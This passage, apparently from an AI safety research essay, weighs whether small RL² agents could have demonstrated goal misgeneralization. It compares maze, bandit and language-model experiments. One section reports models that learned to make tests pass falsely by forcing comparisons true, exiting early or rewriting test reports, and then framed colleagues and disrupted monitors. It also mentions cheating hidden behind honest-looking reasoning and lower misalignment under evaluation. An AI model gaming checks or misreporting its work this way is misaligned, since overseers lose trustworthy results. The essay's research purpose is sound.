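Making exceptions ten times rarer delays the ideal agent by only about one pull but reduces the pressure against a preference for red by a factor of ten. An experimenter could therefore have trained groups of agents at all four levels and looked for the level at which persistence appeared. The amount of training limits how rare the exceptions can be, since an agent that sees 10,000 coloured lifetimes would meet only one exception at the lowest level.

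Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy. Instead of maximizing average return, training can minimize the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \left[ \text{best return on } \Lambda - \text{return of } \pi \text{ on } \Lambda \right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy and Λ is the adversary's distribution of levels. If the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent changes. Any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem is also within ε of the best return on any later mixture of the same levels.

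In practice, this worked when the adversary could measure regret accurately. A version given the best possible return in each maze prevented the failure at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to 1 in 100,000. With estimated regret, the method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, because good outcomes were so rare there that it underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

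In a simple bandit, the experimenter knows the payouts and can calculate the regret exactly. If agents preferred red after ordinary training, the experimenter could train a new group on more lifetimes chosen for high regret. If that group had no preference, the rarity of exceptions would explain the original result well. But the guarantee is weaker for bandits than for visible mazes, because even an ideal agent has some regret while it learns which lever is better.

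### Language models that learned to cheat

A different failure, reward hacking, has attracted attention in language models. A model hacks its reward when it earns reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, the model scores well on the reward it was trained on. Researchers want to know whether learning to cheat in this way also changes how a model behaves in other situations.

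According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, Anthropic demonstrated in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments then behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, could not inspect those models or the details of their training, so they repeated the experiment with open models and published the results in March 2026.

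The researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. Three cheats worked in every environment. A model could make every comparison return "true", end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one version of the experiment, the researchers described these cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents about the cheats and did not mention the cheats in the prompt.

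All four models learned to use the cheats under most training settings when the cheats were in the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents. The researchers trained two seeds of each model in this version and then gave them several misalignment evaluations. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model classed as misaligned in two of these evaluations, and the overall score.

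| Network | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Each overall score is the sum of four published rates divided by six, so it understates the average for those four evaluations, which would be about 19% for the first network. Most of the increase came from Frame Colleague.

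Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no way to cheat. The increase in misalignment was significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become slightly misaligned. The artificial documents made two of the four models more misaligned even before reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. The models consistently learned to cheat, but whether they became misaligned varied.

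Other results are mixed too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models trained to reward hack became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, though o3-mini showed no increase in an evaluation about made-up facts. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov reported that two models learned to cheat in a varied set of coding environments. The models also cheated in environments with a different structure and became more inclined to seek reward, but they did not become egregiously misaligned.

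The closest RL² equivalent to a model that seeks reward in this way is an agent that pulls the striped lever, which raises its reward input but earns no training reward. Because the coding models did earn training reward by cheating, the lever test more cleanly separates an attraction to the signal from a policy that training has directly reinforced.

Two further experiments with language models involve something closer to an inner learner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which a computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its weights did not change, so it must have learned to ask from the examples in its prompt. It may simply have inferred the wrong task, since every example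 included questions.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could learn to game a task's specification by repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within the prompt, a process the researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. As in RL², the models adapted without changing their weights, but developers had not trained them on a distribution of bandits or mazes chosen to produce that ability.

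### The demonstrations side by side

Every row of this table describes an experiment that researchers ran, except the RL² row, which describes what a well-designed test could have offered if it had found a misdirected agent.

| Demonstration | Found or constructed | Still competent? | Identifiable inner learner? | Observes its reward? | Resemblance to deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² bandit or grid, 2018 (hypothetical) | constructed | checked with control tasks | yes | yes, at every step | very low |
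| CoinRun and mazes, Langosco and colleagues | constructed | yes | no, no memory | no | low |
| Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues | constructed | yes, with a partial shift to the right goal | not tested | no | low |
| Misleading partner, Shah and colleagues | found in an existing agent | yes | yes | yes | low |
| Mazes with rare exceptions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | constructed | yes | no, no memory | no | low |
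| Gopher's unnecessary questions, Shah and colleagues | constructed | yes | yes, learning from the prompt | no | moderate |
| Reward-hacking models, Golechha and colleagues | cheats constructed, wider misalignment not directly trained | yes | not tested | no reward input described | highest, though simplified |

The demonstration with the misleading partner is the closest to the 2018 designs, because its agent adapted and received penalties as observations. However, the agent had never met a misleading partner in training. An RL² test would have addressed this by including rare exceptions in training.

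### What a small agent would have added

An experimenter using RL² can measure how many times an agent fails before it changes its behavior, whereas the original CoinRun agents could not correct themselves. This difference is the strongest reason to think a 2018 experiment would have added something.

The inner learner is explicit only in that we know the adaptation happens in the activations, and its goal would still be hard to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent (2026)* uses a more transparent policy, a decision tree. In a case study, the agent trained on a single grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned enough to solve that grid but not the general task of reaching the goal. However, training on one fixed grid may have taught it a route rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition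 for goal misgeneralization for this reason. An RL² network trained on many grids would be harder to read but better suited to testing for a misaligned goal.

Experimenters could also compute the ideal behaviour. In the two-lever bandit, they could calculate that an agent should switch levers after three failures, then observe that it kept pulling the same lever through 50. No comparable number exists for a language model that frames a colleague. But this advantage disappears quickly as tasks become more realistic, so it would make sense to use bandits to measure persistence and grids with walls to establish that the behaviour is directed at a goal.

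Finally, an experimenter could have trained many agents. Training 100 bandit agents for 2 million steps each would take 200 million steps, as many as one CoinRun agent, with a much smaller network and no images. If each bandit agent needed 200 million steps to rule out undertraining, there would be no saving in steps, but each step would still take much less compute. If none of 20 agents preferred red, the true share that prefer red could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. If none of 100 did, that limit would fall to 3%. The two seeds of Olmo 7B gave misaligned responses 65% and 39% of the time in the same evaluation, and two networks are too few to estimate the typical result.

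A small agent that only pulls levers and has no concept of an evaluation also avoids two problems that arise with language models. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than instructing it to behave ethically, although the samples were small. They also found that a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour could lead it to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt.

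### Objections to the 2018 experiments

The designers of an RL² agent choose a recurrent network, give it rewards as input and train it on tasks that it can solve only by adapting. A critic could reasonably say that they built in the inner learner, so finding one provides no evidence about whether such learners arise by themselves.

The best reply is that the designers choose the conditions for learning but not the learned algorithm or its aim. They never tell the network to prefer red, so if it develops that preference despite receiving evidence against it at every step, training produced the preference. This reply works for claims about what an inner learner pursues, but not for the claim that inner learners emerge unexpectedly, which no result from RL² could support. Language models that adapt to examples or feedback in their prompts are better evidence for that claim.

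A related complaint is that the experimenter chooses a proxy and then a change that separates it from reward. With enough attempts, someone will find a change that breaks the agent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples were deliberately designed and so provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

One convincing case is enough to show that a failure is possible, though, and careful design makes it more convincing. A failure also doesn't always need an outside change. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent's own improvement changed its situation. The agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left, and it kept learning throughout. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every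 tree and earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

This reply supports the claim that the failure can happen, but not a claim about how often it does. Experiments on small agents could also have provided some evidence on frequency. Before looking at any results, an experimenter could list 30 features that never vary in training, such as colours, positions and the length of a lifetime, then vary each one separately in 20 agents and report every outcome. The fraction of outcomes that were failures would apply only to those tasks and features, but it would be more informative than one selected failure. Shah and colleagues propose measuring such a fraction as future work.

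The hardest objection to answer is that a 48-unit network doesn't show what larger systems would do. A defender could reply that the mechanism doesn't depend on size. If exceptions are rare, following a proxy loses little reward in training, and the result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies to any system whose training stops slightly short of the optimum. But their theorem shows only that a proxy-following policy is among those training might find. A larger network could learn more from rare exceptions, or training could bring it closer to the optimum.

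The language-model results don't support the reply. In the prompted version of the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the larger Olmo model had the higher misalignment score, but in the version with artificial documents the smaller one did. The 120-billion-parameter model showed only a minimal increase in the prompted version, and when the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, its score fell significantly compared with its baselines. The models also differ in their earlier training, so their results can't be attributed to size. A positive RL² result would have been little more than a reason to run the same test on larger agents.

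### How sceptics might have answered in 2018

Nobody recorded a reaction to experiments that nobody ran, so what follows is an inference from the reception of the CoinRun results in 2021.

Readers who already worked on AI safety were enthusiastic about those results. The researchers expected this audience to find it obvious that such failures exist, and hoped to persuade the wider machine learning community. One reader was glad that someone had finally run the experiments and found the CoinRun example particularly clear. Another thought the videos of agents missing the coin were among the project's main strengths and asked for shorter clips to share. A reader with expertise in interpreting CoinRun agents had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

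The questions from these readers were more technical. One asked why agents died or got stuck more often as the experimenters randomized more coins in training. The same reader thought going to the top right corner of a maze was much more complex than always moving right, and noticed that randomizing 2% of coins cut the failure rate to about a third. The interpretability expert pointed out that one network had been trained on a different version of CoinRun. The changed levels were therefore even less familiar to it than the researchers had realized, which made their measurements of its internals harder to interpret.

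Before the work appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2022, Langosco and colleagues added a formal definition and tested how far the cheese had to move in training before agents stopped relying on the corner. They also renamed "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization". Other groups followed with their own demonstrations. So the results reached machine learning researchers outside AI safety, at least after the team had made the claim more precise.

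In 2018, a sceptic would probably have found the results easier to dismiss than later demonstrations. RL² agents were already known to do badly on unfamiliar tasks, so the natural response would have been that this was just poor generalization. A video of an agent repeatedly pulling a red lever would also have been dull. An agent that walks around new walls to reach a red object, even after many penalties, would have been harder to dismiss. A sceptic might then have asked whether a few more exceptions in training would fix the problem, and the later maze results suggest that they often would.

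Supporters might also have caused difficulties by claiming more than the results could support. *Institutional AI (2026)* calls studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", although Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The temptation to overclaim would have been greater with RL², because its agents visibly learn within a lifetime. In the 2020 argument over Botvinick's work, some readers took that ability alone as evidence of mesa-optimization. A red-lever result two years earlier could easily have led to the same argument, this time about agents that also pursued a wrong goal.
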